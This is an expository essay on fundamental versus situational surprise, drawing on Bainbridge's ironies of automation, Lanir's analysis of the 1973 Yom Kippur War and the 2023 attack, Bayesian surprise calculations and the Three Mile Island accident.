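# Fundamental and situational surprise in complex automated systems

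## How the people in charge of an automated system come to be surprised

An automated system surprises the people responsible for it when it does something that their beliefs about it ruled out or did not account for. A situational surprise only supplies a missing detail, such as the hour when a familiar fault occurs, while a fundamental surprise shows that a belief was false. Zvi Lanir used these terms to draw the distinction in work on the 1973 Yom Kippur War, and researchers on industrial accidents later adopted it.

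An invented case has elements of both situational and fundamental surprise. At 2:10 one morning, a transfer pump stops at a water-treatment plant. The supervisor on shift sees this on her screen and finds only the hour odd. Pumps stop now and then, and the tank downstream holds six hours of water, so she restarts the pump and notes the time. A week later, a technician traces the stop command to a small controller that a contractor fitted nine years earlier to rest the pump after every 500 running hours. Nobody now at the plant knew it was there, and earlier shifts had blamed the same stops on a worn breaker. No water ever spilled, but the supervisor had been wrong to believe that only the control room could command the pump.

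The supervisor is the plant's *operator*, the person who runs the system directly, as a pilot flies an airliner. The *overseers* are all the people responsible for the system's behaviour: the operator, the developers, the managers and the regulator. Each of them has a *mental model*, a set of beliefs about how the system works, what it can do and how it can fail. In ordinary speech, an *expectation* is a belief about the future. *Surprise*, an encyclopedia article on the psychology of surprise by Reisenzein, Meyer and Niepel, uses the word for any belief, because people can also be surprised by the past (the train has already left) or by something timeless (a theorem follows from the axioms). The wider sense fits the pump example because the supervisor was wrong about a cabinet rather than about a future event.

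### Supervising through a display

Someone who works a pump by hand hears it, sets its speed and sees what each adjustment does. Automation removes most of that contact. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants with some examples from the flight deck, describes the work that remains. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator the ones they could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to check that the automatic system is working and, when it is not, take over or call someone more experienced. This leads to Bainbridge's first irony, that the operator may matter more as the control system becomes more advanced.

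An automatic controller corrects for disturbances, so it can "camouflage" a failure, as Bainbridge put it, and keep it from showing on the operator's display. Suppose the tank in the invented plant springs a leak. As the leak grows, the level controller opens the inlet valve further, and the level on the screen stays flat until the valve is fully open. By then the leak is large. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously rather than decline gradually, although engineers praise gradual decline in human performance.

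Operators who seldom act also lose the skill and knowledge they need to understand what they see. Manual skill fades without practice, so a former expert who takes over may make the process oscillate and then be unable to tell whether the fault or her own control actions are responsible. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people build it by acting and seeing the result, and recall it easily only if they use it often. Operators also need a picture of what the process is doing at the moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to form this picture, but an operator who takes over from automation in an emergency does not have that time.

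Laboratory studies of vigilance, going back to Mackworth in 1950, found that after about half an hour even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails.

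Bainbridge argues that an operator cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules, because the computer makes fully specified decisions faster than a person can and weighs more variables. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable according to her mental model. If that model is wrong, she will miss a fault that happens to resemble normal running, or a hidden controller whose effects look like those of a worn breaker. The problem gets worse when a system has worked acceptably for a long time, because operators stop monitoring it effectively.

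Bainbridge argues from other people's laboratory and plant studies, and in places from anecdote. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She does not measure how often a faded or mistaken mental model leads to an accident. Her account of the mechanism is still persuasive, and it explains why more training does not solve the problem. Simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults. Trainers can teach general problem-solving strategies, but plants tend to teach procedures, which cannot cover everything, so operators have to fill the gaps. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

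*Human capability to cope with unexpected events* (Paries and Somvang, 2017), a literature review written for the Swedish nuclear regulator after the Fukushima accident, reported evidence that the more people train on set responses to anticipated situations, the more an unanticipated one may unsettle them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a recent reply to Bainbridge, goes further and criticises the whole field of human factors for treating variation in human performance as a liability. It argues that few of the field's usual remedies would work if people did not adapt them as they went.

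Overseers further from the control room depend even more heavily on models, which are often on paper. Paries and Somvang describe defence in depth, in which five successive lines of defence should prevent a nuclear accident or limit its effects. All five are based on scenarios that somebody anticipated and considered plausible. A regulator who approves them relies on a safety case as the supervisor relies on her screen.

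### What happens when an expectation fails

Reisenzein and his co-authors describe surprise as the result of a continuous, unconscious comparison between incoming information and a person's schemas, which are organised sets of beliefs that work like informal theories. While the two agree, action goes on more or less automatically. When the discrepancy passes a threshold, the person's ongoing mental activity is interrupted, her attention turns to the event, and she feels surprised. She then checks that she saw correctly, looks for a cause, judges whether the event is good or bad for her, and decides whether it calls for action. If this analysis gives her reason to, she corrects, extends or restructures the schema.

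An event can conflict with a person's beliefs in two ways. Reisenzein and colleagues call it *misexpected* if it contradicts a specific belief about that event, as when Mary is waiting for Bob, hears a knock, and Bill comes in. It is *unexpected* in the strict sense if it contradicts a background belief, as when Mary has no particular visitor in mind but believes that Bill is at a conference abroad. The surprises that overseers meet are often of this second kind. The supervisor assumed that only the control room could command the pump, but she had never had occasion to think about it explicitly.

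The last step in this sequence may not happen, or may happen in the wrong place. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, reviewed research on pilots and a number of recent incidents. They concluded that when pilots perform poorly in unexpected situations, it is often because they have not sufficiently adapted their "frame", a learned knowledge structure, to the situation. The earlier shifts at the pump made much the same mistake, though without time pressure. They noticed the stops, found a cause that fitted what they already believed, and went back to work without correcting the false belief.

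Paries and Somvang list four reasons why an event may be unexpected: nobody had thought of it, or people had thought of it but were wrong about its frequency, its size, or the mechanism behind it. An overseer who misunderstood the mechanism may have to doubt everything she had inferred from it, whereas she can correct a wrong frequency by revising a number.

### Startle, rarity and severity

Pilots and investigators often say "startle" when they mean surprise. Startle is a reflex response to a sudden, intense signal such as a pistol shot. It begins about 40 milliseconds after the signal, whereas surprise takes at least 200 to 300 milliseconds. Startled people shut their eyes, while surprised people open them wide if their faces show anything. A loud bang can startle someone who expected it, and a silent gap on a screen can surprise people without startling them.

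Rivera, Talone and colleagues (2014), in *Startle and Surprise on the Flight Deck*, reviewed twenty years of voluntary incident reports by American airline and commuter crews. Of 134 reports in which crew members described themselves with the word "startle", only 49 described anything like a reflex or an intense signal. In the other 85, the crew members probably meant surprise. In one first-person report, a captain pulled back a power lever and turned the aircraft round for Atlanta without consulting his colleague. None of the 49 true startles led to a bad outcome for the pilots. A single reviewer coded the reports, and a database of voluntary reports leaves out most of the worst accidents, so the finding is better evidence of how pilots use the word than of how dangerous startle is.

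A later experiment, reported in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026), distinguished startle from surprise. In a moving simulator, 26 professional pilots flew eight short flights and afterwards rated each event for startle and for surprise on scales from 1 to 5. A lightning strike, on a night when the weather report had mentioned thunderstorms, scored highest of all on startle (3.28) but lowest of the six abnormal events on surprise (3.44). A main flight display that silently went black scored 2.07 on startle and 3.94 on surprise. During the flights the pilots also had to sort spoken numbers into odd and even. Their answers were about 49 milliseconds slower for each additional point of startle, while surprise had no significant association with speed once the analysis allowed for startle and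 for differences between flights. Chen, Landman and colleagues suspect that the surprising events were too easy to explain, so the pilots had little rethinking to do. That seems likely, since pilots can respond to a blank screen with a working backup beside it without changing their understanding of the aircraft.

An event can be rare without being surprising, although the two are easy to confuse because rare events usually do surprise people. Science News Letter's *Thirteen Spades* (1935) reported that the chance of being dealt thirteen spades at bridge is one in 635,013,559,600. Any other particular hand is just as unlikely, yet players are routinely dealt such hands without being surprised.

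Statisticians use two measures to separate the cases. *Surprisal* is the improbability of an observation on a logarithmic scale, about 39 bits for any bridge hand. *Bayesian surprise*, which Itti and Baldi proposed, is how much the observation changes the observer's beliefs. *Novelty or Surprise?* gives the example of an observer who has only two models of the world and sees something that both make very improbable. Surprisal is high, but the observation doesn't favour either model, so Bayesian surprise is close to zero. The same is true of an ordinary bridge hand, but thirteen spades is different because a second model, in which somebody arranged the pack, makes that hand far more probable than chance does.

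The pump can be put into numbers as well. Say that the technician gives 99 per cent to the belief that only the control room commands the pump and 1 per cent to a second controller. He then finds in the log two stops exactly 500 running hours apart. Let that coincidence have a chance of 1 in 1,000 on the first belief and 1 in 2 on the other. By Bayes' theorem the probability of a second controller becomes 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.00099), or about 83 per cent. Surprisal is only 7.4 bits, far less than for a hand of cards. Bayesian surprise, for which the formula is

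Σ P(model | data) × log₂ [ P(model | data) / P(model) ],

comes to 4.9 bits, because one line in a log has overturned what he thought about the plant.

The measure only captures shifts in belief among models the observer already considers. The supervisor had never thought of a second controller and so gave it zero probability, which no evidence can raise under Bayes' theorem. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025), a paper on autonomous systems, adds that an observer with a great deal of past data becomes "stubborn": each new observation changes the observer's beliefs less, and a rare but meaningful anomaly may pass as noise. Supervisors with long experience of a reliable machine have this kind of past data.

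Common events can also surprise people. Research that Rivera and his co-authors cite found that most of the surprises in aviation incident reports began with a routine occurrence or procedure. Every day, air traffic controllers tell crews to circle in a holding pattern, but they seldom do so in good weather, so a crew told to hold under a clear sky may well be surprised.

A surprising event is not necessarily a severe one. According to Reisenzein and his colleagues, surprise in itself is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and how it feels depends on a separate judgement about whether the event is good or bad. On the flight deck, the term *automation surprise* covers automation that does something its operator did not expect or cannot explain. *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise* notes that surprises there are common and often inconsequential. The simulator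 flights support this. Pilots rated an engine failure after take-off and the blank display almost equally surprising, at 4.01 and 3.94. The engine failure, which they had to counter with column and pedals, slowed their answers to the spoken numbers by 0.46 seconds compared with the runway and cut their accuracy by 30 percentage points. The blank display slowed their answers by 0.17 seconds and cut accuracy by about 2 points.

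The severity of an event may be unrelated to how much it damages people's beliefs about the system. A storm that floods a plant exactly as the engineers predicted may ruin it without teaching them anything. The stopped pump harmed nobody, but after the technician's discovery the supervisor could no longer be sure what else on the site responded to commands she did not give. The subject from here on is how much of the mental model a surprise damages, which can range from a single detail to the beliefs on which the others rest.

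## Lanir's distinction and the 1973 war

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish fast day of Yom Kippur. Israel's defence depended on calling up its reservists, and the army counted on military intelligence to warn it early enough to do so. The warning did not come in time. Israel won on the battlefield after 19 days, with substantial American help, but more than 2,600 of its soldiers died, and some of its leaders had thought the country's existence was at stake.

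### What military intelligence believed

Analysts in the military intelligence directorate relied on a set of assumptions that Israelis later called "the conception". They thought that Egypt wanted to retake the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967, but that the Israeli Air Force was too strong for the large campaign this would require. They therefore expected President Anwar Sadat to wait until the Soviet bloc had supplied him with advanced strike aircraft or surface-to-surface missiles, and they believed Syria would not fight without Egypt. Since Egypt did not yet have these weapons, the analysts rated war as unlikely.

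The analysts had good grounds for this view, since reliable sources supported it and events had seemed to confirm it several times. During 1972, however, Sadat changed his plan and decided to fight a limited war with the equipment he already had. He would take a modest amount of territory with the help of improved air defences, and so start a political process that would return the rest of Sinai. Egypt's lack of bombers and missiles was no longer a reason to expect peace, but the analysts kept treating it as one.

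Israel had plenty of warnings. King Hussein of Jordan warned the prime minister, Golda Meir, several weeks before the war. The Egyptian and Syrian armies were visibly in emergency deployment along the borders, and Egyptian soldiers reportedly had permission to break the Ramadan fast. On the night of 4 October, Israel's military intelligence directorate learned from intercepted communications that the families of Soviet advisers were leaving Syria. The next night Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian who spied for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, warned its director of the attack when they met in London.

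Little of this information was lost. The analysts collected the reports, showed them to decision-makers and explained them in ways that fitted the conception. In *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”* (2025), Shmuel Bar, a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, describes one way the error persisted. Israeli analysts took the troop movements for an exercise, American intelligence accepted their reading and passed it back to Israel, and the Israelis then treated it as support for their view.

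More reports did not help because the analysts used the conception to interpret each of them. They knew fairly well how ready the two armies were but did not ask what new plan that readiness might serve. Eli Ze'ira, the head of the directorate, later testified that the departure of the Soviet families had troubled him because he could not clearly explain it. He kept the conception anyway. The directorate's leaders still held to it a few hours before the war, when the political and military leadership was already preparing to fight.

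Afterwards, Ze'ira and his head of research, Arieh Shalev, blamed the collection agencies for not supplying the most relevant information. If they were right, one better report would have prevented the surprise. Zvi Lanir thought they had misunderstood what happened.

### Lanir and the Websters

Lanir had worked on political forecasting for the Israeli government. *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975* (Lanir and Kahneman, 2006) describes how he and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman tried to apply a formal method of analysis to a pressing problem for the foreign minister, while Lanir led a newly founded government research centre. Lanir set out his theory of surprise in a Hebrew book in 1983 and again in English in *Fundamental Surprises*, a monograph that the group Decision Research published in 1986.

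Lanir thought Israeli intelligence had used the wrong method. Its analysts generalised from accumulated observations, which suits tactical questions such as where a unit is, but does little to help them notice that an opponent has changed his aims. He also thought the war had shown that Israel had misjudged itself as well as Egypt. *Early Warning Revisited* (Shapira, 2025) quotes his book as describing a realisation that "Israel's self-image, including perceptions of its military and societal strength, was flawed". By this account, the war showed Israelis that they had been wrong to think their army would deter any attack.

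Lanir explained the distinction with an apocryphal story about the lexicographer Noah Webster. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994), a report on accidents in complex systems, reproduces it at length. Webster came home unexpectedly and found his wife in the arms of his servant. "You surprised me," she said. "And you have astonished me," he replied. Mrs Webster's surprise is situational and her husband's is fundamental. Lanir identified four differences between the two kinds.

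One difference is what the event refutes. Mrs Webster knew about the affair and knew that somebody might discover it. She was wrong about when, but her beliefs about herself, her husband and their marriage still held. Mr Webster had been wrong about himself, his wife and their marriage, and had not known that there was anything to be uncertain about. Lanir added that astonishment is the more intense feeling, but intensity alone is a poor guide to which kind of surprise has occurred. The blank display in the flight simulator, for instance, greatly surprised the pilots but probably did not change their beliefs about the aircraft.

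Mrs Webster could also have said in advance what to watch for. She feared her husband's return, and she knew where and roughly when to expect it, so she could have posted a lookout on the road. Her husband could not have listed things to check, because what he walked in on was a small part of a larger situation that he did not suspect. The Israeli analysts did have a list, which included the arrival of bombers and missiles. They had derived that item from their mistaken belief, so watching for it more closely would only have reassured them.

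The other two differences, in the value of advance information and in the difficulty of learning, need more room.

### What advance information would have done

Mrs Webster could have avoided the whole scene if she had known one fact, that her husband would be home early. Secondary accounts of Lanir differ on what advance information would have done for her husband. In the passage that Woods and colleagues reproduce, "No single piece of information could have prevented Mr. Webster's astonishment." Wears and Webb (2011), in *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, a paper on a computer failure at a hospital, summarise Lanir as holding that in a fundamental surprise the advance information causes the surprise.

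The two versions are compatible. Suppose a friend had written to Webster the day before. If he had believed the letter, it would have astonished him at his desk, before he ever reached the doorway. If he had dismissed it as malicious, he would still have been astonished the next day. Lanir's own wording is the safer statement of his view because it covers both cases, while the version in Wears and Webb covers only the first.

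Lanir denied only that a single piece of information could have spared the husband the shock, so his wording also allows that the husband could have changed his mind gradually. Lanir accepted that precursors usually come before the critical incident, and that an outsider could have worked out the state of the marriage from them. Outsiders have less reason to discount evidence against a view they don't hold. A husband who took such evidence seriously over several months might have revised his view without a sudden shock.

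Marwan's warning in London is the closest equivalent in 1973 to the friend's letter. In *The Strategic Surprise of 7 October as an Absurd Fundamental Surprise*, Roi Naon, a reserve lieutenant colonel who has written on Lanir in Hebrew, calls it a "golden" report, one so reliable and clear that it undermined the conception in the decision-makers' minds about twelve hours before the attack. They still found out that they had been wrong about Egypt, but they did so before the shooting started, which gave them some hours to act, although too few to mobilise properly. Advance information can therefore help a great deal in a fundamental surprise even when it can't prevent one, because a false belief may do less harm if people find out earlier that it is wrong.

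### An explanation that nobody had listed

According to Naon's summary of Lanir's book, further information does not help in such a situation, because people reject it or adapt it to the conception. The usual tools for making decisions under uncertainty are also ineffective. The following calculation illustrates one reason, using invented figures, and is not Lanir's.

An analyst wants to explain a military build-up on a border. She considers two explanations, an exercise and a bluff to win concessions, and gives them prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Then come reports that fit neither of them, for instance that foreign advisers are sending their families home. Say that these reports have a probability of 0.000001 if the build-up is an exercise and 0.00001 if it is a bluff. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a bluff becomes

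(0.1 × 0.00001) / (0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.00001) = 0.000001 / 0.0000019 ≈ 0.53.

The analyst has done the arithmetic correctly and now leans towards a bluff, although the reports would be very unlikely under either explanation she considered. She never listed a third explanation, a limited war. If its prior probability is only 0.001 and the probability of the reports given a limited war is 0.1, the product is 0.0001, more than fifty times the sum of the products for the other two. The limited war then has a posterior probability of about 98 per cent.

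The Bayesian surprise of the reports, which measures how much they change the analyst's beliefs, is about 0.8 bits with two explanations on the list and about 9.7 bits with three. An analyst with the shorter list would be only mildly surprised by reports that should have overturned her view.

The reports had a probability of about 1 in 500,000 under her two explanations together, which might make her suspect that something was missing. But a low probability proves little by itself, since any particular hand at bridge is also very improbable. She would have to think of another explanation that made the reports much more likely.

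She could have been very sceptical of that explanation without much harm. If she had given the limited war a prior probability of 1 in 100,000, the evidence would still have raised it to about a third. Leaving it off the list, as the pump supervisor did with the second controller, meant that no evidence could make it more probable.

Naon makes a similar distinction without the mathematics, using the well-known example of a turkey that a farmer feeds for 1,000 days and kills on the next. The turkey thinks slaughter very unlikely because the farmer seems fond of it, and Naon counts its death as an ordinary fundamental surprise. He would call the surprise "absurd" if the turkey had thought the farmer incapable of killing, because the event would then have been outside what it considered possible. Naon compares an analyst who considers an event impossible to a mathematician whose work leads to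 a division by zero. Both discard the result and look for a mistake, even though the analyst is discarding a sound warning.

Naon puts the 1973 war in the ordinary class. Israeli analysts accepted that the Egyptian army might be technically able to cross the Suez Canal, but they thought it would not try until certain conditions held. Their list of possibilities included war but not Sadat's reason for starting one. The calculation covers a missing explanation of this kind, but not the part of Lanir's theory about what people believe about themselves.

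### Whose surprise it is

The Websters experienced the same event, but only one of them had to rethink basic beliefs. Whether a surprise is situational or fundamental therefore depends on what the person experiencing it believed beforehand. The attack of 6 October was neither kind of surprise to the people in Cairo who had planned it.

There may have been a similar difference within the Israeli services. Zvi Zamir, the director of Mossad in 1973, later claimed that he had passed on information about Sadat's new strategy. Ze'ira denied it. If Zamir is right and had taken the information seriously, he learned little more from the outbreak of war than its date, whereas Ze'ira had to accept that Egypt would fight without the weapons he had expected it to wait for. Wears and Webb found this kind of division between the technical staff and the senior managers at their hospital.

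A person can also experience both kinds of surprise in a single event. Wears and Webb quote Lanir's image of plaster falling off a wall, which reveals the cracks beneath but does not explain how they formed. The Israelis had not known the date of the attack, and when they investigated why they had missed it, they found the faults in the conception.

Lanir's concept was narrower than the one now in use. As Woods and colleagues report it, a fundamental surprise is a sudden revelation that people's perception of *themselves* is incompatible with the reality around them. One example is the launch of Sputnik, which changed what Americans thought about their own country. Wears and Webb widened the idea to basic beliefs about "how things work", which can include how a machine works. *National Preparedness for Expected Surprises and Crises* (2022), a paper in Hebrew by Shlomo Hasson and Rafael Rudnik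 of the Hebrew University, loosens it further by describing strategic surprise as "fundamental" and tactical surprise as "situational". This turns a distinction about beliefs into one about scale, although people can expect even an enormous attack.

Whether the stopped pump at the water-treatment plant counts as a fundamental surprise depends on which sense of the term is used. The hidden controller meets Lanir's narrower test only if it changed how the supervisor saw her own position, for example as the person in command of the site. It meets the wider test because she had misunderstood how the plant worked. The wider test is more practical for accidents, because investigators can often learn what people believed about a machine from manuals, drawings and interviews, while it is harder to establish how people saw themselves.

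### How hard it is to learn

Mrs Webster knew that, given a second chance, she could avoid being surprised by arranging for someone to warn her. Her husband would have had to give up some of his deepest beliefs, and Lanir described how he might avoid doing so. He might blame the servant for attacking an innocent woman or, if that did not hold up, decide that his wife had suffered a momentary lapse. Lanir thought that people in general look for such external and incidental causes, and so treat an astonishment as a mere surprise. Later writers call this the fundamental surprise error.

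Israel's official response to 1973 had elements of both kinds of learning. The government set up a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, which published its main observations in 1974. Most of the people it wanted removed from their posts were intelligence officers, including Ze'ira, Shalev and the head of the Egyptian branch, which resembles blaming the servant. But the commission also called for a culture of critical thinking and wanted to end the directorate's monopoly on national assessments by building up analysis in Mossad, the foreign ministry and the army's regional commands. These proposals addressed the more general problem that one view could dominate and nobody had the standing to challenge it.

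The commission said little about how analysts should reason from evidence to a conclusion, although Lanir thought the problem lay there. When Sadat flew to Israel in 1977 to begin a peace process, the directorate still thought the visit might be part of a deception. It had again missed a change in his aims. Amos Yadlin, who later headed the directorate, said in 2013 that the trauma of 1973 had kept Israeli intelligence too focused on warning of war for several decades. The services had changed a good deal, but much of the effort went into avoiding another failure to foresee an attack like the one in 1973.

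### Whether 1973 was a fundamental surprise

Some Israelis denied early on that the war had refuted any deep belief. Chaim Bar-Lev, a former chief of staff, distinguished between surprise in method, in place and in time, and argued that the Arabs had achieved only surprise in time. In *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, Shlaim (1976) replied that the attack had arguably surprised Israel in all three respects.

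Naon gives an example that supports Shlaim on method. The Israeli army knew that Egyptian infantry had anti-tank missiles, but it had not expected the infantry to use them as a screen against the tanks that rushed to relieve the outposts along the canal. The losses badly weakened the Israeli division there. Even a surprise in all three respects might be situational, though, because an army can learn about a new infantry tactic without changing its view of the enemy or of itself.

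Bar rejects Lanir's label and calls the 1973 war a situational surprise because Israeli intelligence was already focused mainly on the two attacking armies. He defines a surprise as situational if it comes from a known threat that people thought improbable at the time, and fundamental if they had never considered the scenario possible. The atomic bomb was a fundamental surprise to Japan's leaders by this definition, as was the Iranian revolution to the Western and Israeli intelligence services.

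Much of this dispute is about words. Bar's criterion is whether the threat was among those an intelligence service had orders to watch, while Lanir's is whether the surprise overturned people's beliefs about the threat and about themselves. Israel may have known exactly who its enemies were and still have been wrong about what would deter them. Bar's definition has the practical advantage that historians can check what a service had orders to watch. It also predicts that a service surprised by a known enemy should recover quickly, because it already has linguists, sources and maps. Bar says that Israeli intelligence could draw on a wide range of capabilities once the war had begun.

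The evidence for Lanir's reading is strong for the directorate but weaker for the nation. Documents from the days before the war record the conception, which the attack plainly refuted, and the analysts' reasons for dismissing the warnings. No comparable record shows that Israelis as a whole discovered a flaw in their self-image, so that claim rests on how one interprets the shock that followed.

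Other scholars doubt that explaining the failure requires anything specific to Israel's beliefs. Gat (2024) writes in *Strategic Surprise—Always?* that every attacker who attempted surprise in the twentieth century achieved it. If so, Israel would probably have been surprised in 1973 even with a different conception. Shapira's review of the literature cites Richard Betts for the related view that analysts' built-in cognitive biases make such failures inevitable, and Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott on the role of individual analysts' and leaders' psychology. None of this directly contradicts Lanir, because how often surprise succeeds does not determine which beliefs the surprised side will have to give up.

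### The attack of 7 October 2023

Hamas attacked southern Israel from Gaza fifty years and a day after the Yom Kippur War began, and Israeli writers soon took up Lanir's terms again. Shapira, a retired intelligence colonel, calls the attack a fundamental surprise. By his account, Israeli leaders believed that earlier military operations had deterred Hamas, that the border barrier had made tunnel raids pointless, and that money from Qatar and permits to work in Israel gave Hamas reasons to keep the peace. In 2022, military intelligence officials had obtained a Hamas plan for a large attack, which the Israelis called "Jericho Wall", and judged it "imaginary".

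During 2023, military intelligence and the internal security service warned the government that Israel's ability to deter its enemies was weakening. They seem not to have applied the warning to Gaza. The head of research at military intelligence expected an attack from the north. As in 1973, the analysts noticed a change but did not connect it with the belief it undermined.

Over the previous two decades, the army's officers had even learned to look for "relevancy gaps", a term from Lanir's work for deep mismatches between how an organisation describes reality and reality itself. Lanir held that fundamental surprises begin in such gaps, well before the event. Shapira finds no clear link in the army's public documents between looking for these gaps and early warning, which still largely meant detecting an attack. He proposes that intelligence officers and commanders regularly meet to examine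 the assumptions behind their own plans.

Naon goes further and classes the attack as an absurd fundamental surprise. Besides the Jericho Wall plan, he cites press reports of a twelve-hour Hamas exercise near the fence in May 2023 and of fighters switching to Israeli SIM cards the night before the attack. A non-commissioned officer in the signals intelligence unit had warned of a huge raid and given her reasons to the intelligence officer of the Gaza division. For her, the attack would have been at most a situational surprise. Her superiors interpreted the same evidence as preparation for a small incursion because, in Naon's view, they did not think a broad ground manoeuvre by Hamas was possible.

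This is plausible, but the evidence does not settle it. Officers who thought such an attack very improbable might have behaved the same way as officers who thought it impossible, and Naon had no official investigation to draw on. He writes that before the post-1973 reforms, a junior analyst could not have carried a dissenting assessment so far. The reforms gave her a hearing, but her superiors still rejected her assessment. Yoni Hertz, in the Hebrew chapter *On Surprise, Framing and Intelligence Research*, is harsher about the review department whose task was to challenge accepted assessments, calling it an artificial mechanism that cannot challenge the blinding frame that the analysts' ordinary method creates. He wants every study to cover the full range of an adversary's options.

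Bar again disagrees, and describes 7 October as a situational surprise "in the guise of" a fundamental one. Israel had exceptionally detailed intelligence on Hamas and Hezbollah, which it used to go on the offensive soon afterwards. By Bar's test, the fundamental surprise of that war was the Houthi movement in Yemen. Israeli intelligence knew little about the movement and took a long time to learn more.

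*Bringing Politics Back In* (2024), an article on the same attack, argues that psychological and organisational explanations miss how civilian leaders' worldviews and priorities determine whether they challenge, discount or ignore warnings. If so, better methods for analysts would fix only part of the problem, because civilian leaders also believed that Hamas would stay quiet, and intelligence reforms do not apply to them.

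Some proposed remedies try to avoid preparing for the same attack again. Matania (2025), in *October 7th*, writes for the Israeli Air Force and starts from one general feature of the attack, a surprise that keeps the force from using its full potential for at least several hours. He looks for other scenarios with that feature, however different from a raid out of Gaza. This lesson is broader than the need for a stronger fence, and closer to what Lanir wanted from Mr Webster. Matania still assumes that the hours lost by the air force are the right thing to worry about, which could also be wrong.

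## Three Mile Island and the error of treating a fundamental surprise as a local fault

The American nuclear industry of the 1970s had prepared carefully for one kind of disaster, in which a huge pipe burst and a reactor suddenly lost its cooling water. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania instead lost water through one stuck valve for more than two hours, while its operators worried that it had too much. John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, had just led the presidential inquiry into the accident when he called the fault that began it "extremely small and unimportant" in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* (1979).

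### How the reactor lost its water

In a reactor of this type, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where the heat boils a separate supply of water, the feedwater. The steam drives a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds water with steam above it, keeps the pressure steady. A relief valve on top of the tank opens if the pressure gets too high.

The feedwater stopped at four in the morning. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), thinks the probable cause was a faulty check valve that staff had already tried and failed to fix. The steam generators could no longer remove heat, so the reactor's water grew hotter and expanded, raising the pressure until the relief valve opened, as it should. The reactor shut down, but its core kept producing heat. When the pressure fell, the relief valve stuck open.

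A light on the control panel seemed to show that the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), led by Kemeny, found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. According to Perrow, the utility had installed the light after an earlier failure of the same valve, and had chosen the cheaper kind of indicator. The operators could also have checked the drain pipe below the valve, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, so the pipe's readings were unreliable.

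The water level in the pressurizer also misled the operators. No instrument measured how much water covered the core, so they judged it from that level. This normally works because the pressurizer fills up only when the rest of the circuit is full. But with the valve open, water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so its level rose while the reactor was emptying.

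Emergency pumps had started automatically and were forcing in 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, since this can damage the system, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The President's Commission found that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

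More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The alarm printer fell more than an hour and a half behind. The panel displayed the temperature and pressure of the reactor's water, but the operators had to combine the two readings to tell that the water was turning to steam. Later, hydrogen from the damaged fuel burned and caused a pressure spike. An operator testified that the crew had dismissed the spike as a possible instrument malfunction, which Perrow considers reasonable because some instruments were malfunctioning.

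The fuel cladding failed in about 90 per cent of the rods, and the commission expected the accident to cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion. Very little radiation reached the public. One projection estimated an average of 0.7 additional cancers among some two million people living within 50 miles, of whom about 325,000 would die of cancer anyway. The harm to public health was too small to explain how deeply the accident disturbed the industry.

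### What the industry had planned for

Regulators and manufacturers had decided that the worst possible equipment failure was the break of a large cooling pipe. They studied it diligently and used it as a basis for plant design. They then assumed that if a plant could survive that break, they did not need to worry much about lesser ones.

Preparing for a large break was not enough to prepare for a small leak, because operators play a different role in each. A large break requires a response faster than people can give, so the equipment has to deal with it automatically. A small leak develops slowly and leaves time for operators to help or to make things worse. The planners had therefore concentrated on the accident in which operators mattered least. Engineers who left operators out of their calculations thought they were being cautious, because they assumed operators would help. Roger Mattson,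 who directed systems safety at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told the inquiry that the prevailing "mindset" was that "the operator was a force for good".

The same preoccupation affected estimates of hydrogen. During licensing, the utility and the NRC had agreed that after a large break, hydrogen would take weeks to reach significant levels in the containment building. The smaller accident produced enough hydrogen to burn within ten hours.

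Training had a similar gap. Perrow reports that operators practised the accidents designers had anticipated, which generally had one major cause. They did not simulate multiple failures, he says, because the possible combinations were nearly limitless. He cites testimony that the plant had one or two thousand valves. With 1,000 valves, there are 499,500 pairs that could be wrong at the same time, and about 166 million sets of three.

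Woods and colleagues argue that the accident was a fundamental surprise because the industry had thought of nuclear power as a purely technical system, whose problems each belonged to some branch of engineering. The industry had planned for large equipment failures, but not for several small ones that interacted with mistaken judgements by the crew. At Three Mile Island, the combination of people and machines failed. On this reading, the accident meets even Lanir's narrower test, because it contradicted the industry's view of itself as well as its view of reactors.

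### Lanir's four phases

Lanir described how a fundamental surprise unfolds in four phases, which Woods and colleagues apply to the nuclear industry. It starts with the event itself. The reaction then spreads to matters that have little to do with the event. These wider crises create an opportunity for fundamental learning, which leads to practical changes. Finally, people absorb the changes and reach a new equilibrium.

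At Three Mile Island, the wider crises began within days. NRC officials misinterpreted a burst of radiation and recommended immediate evacuation. Others then wrongly feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel would explode. The governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. Inquiries that had begun with a valve went on to examine the structure of the NRC, how the press got its information and why the surrounding communities had almost no detailed emergency plans. Public confidence in nuclear power fell around the world.

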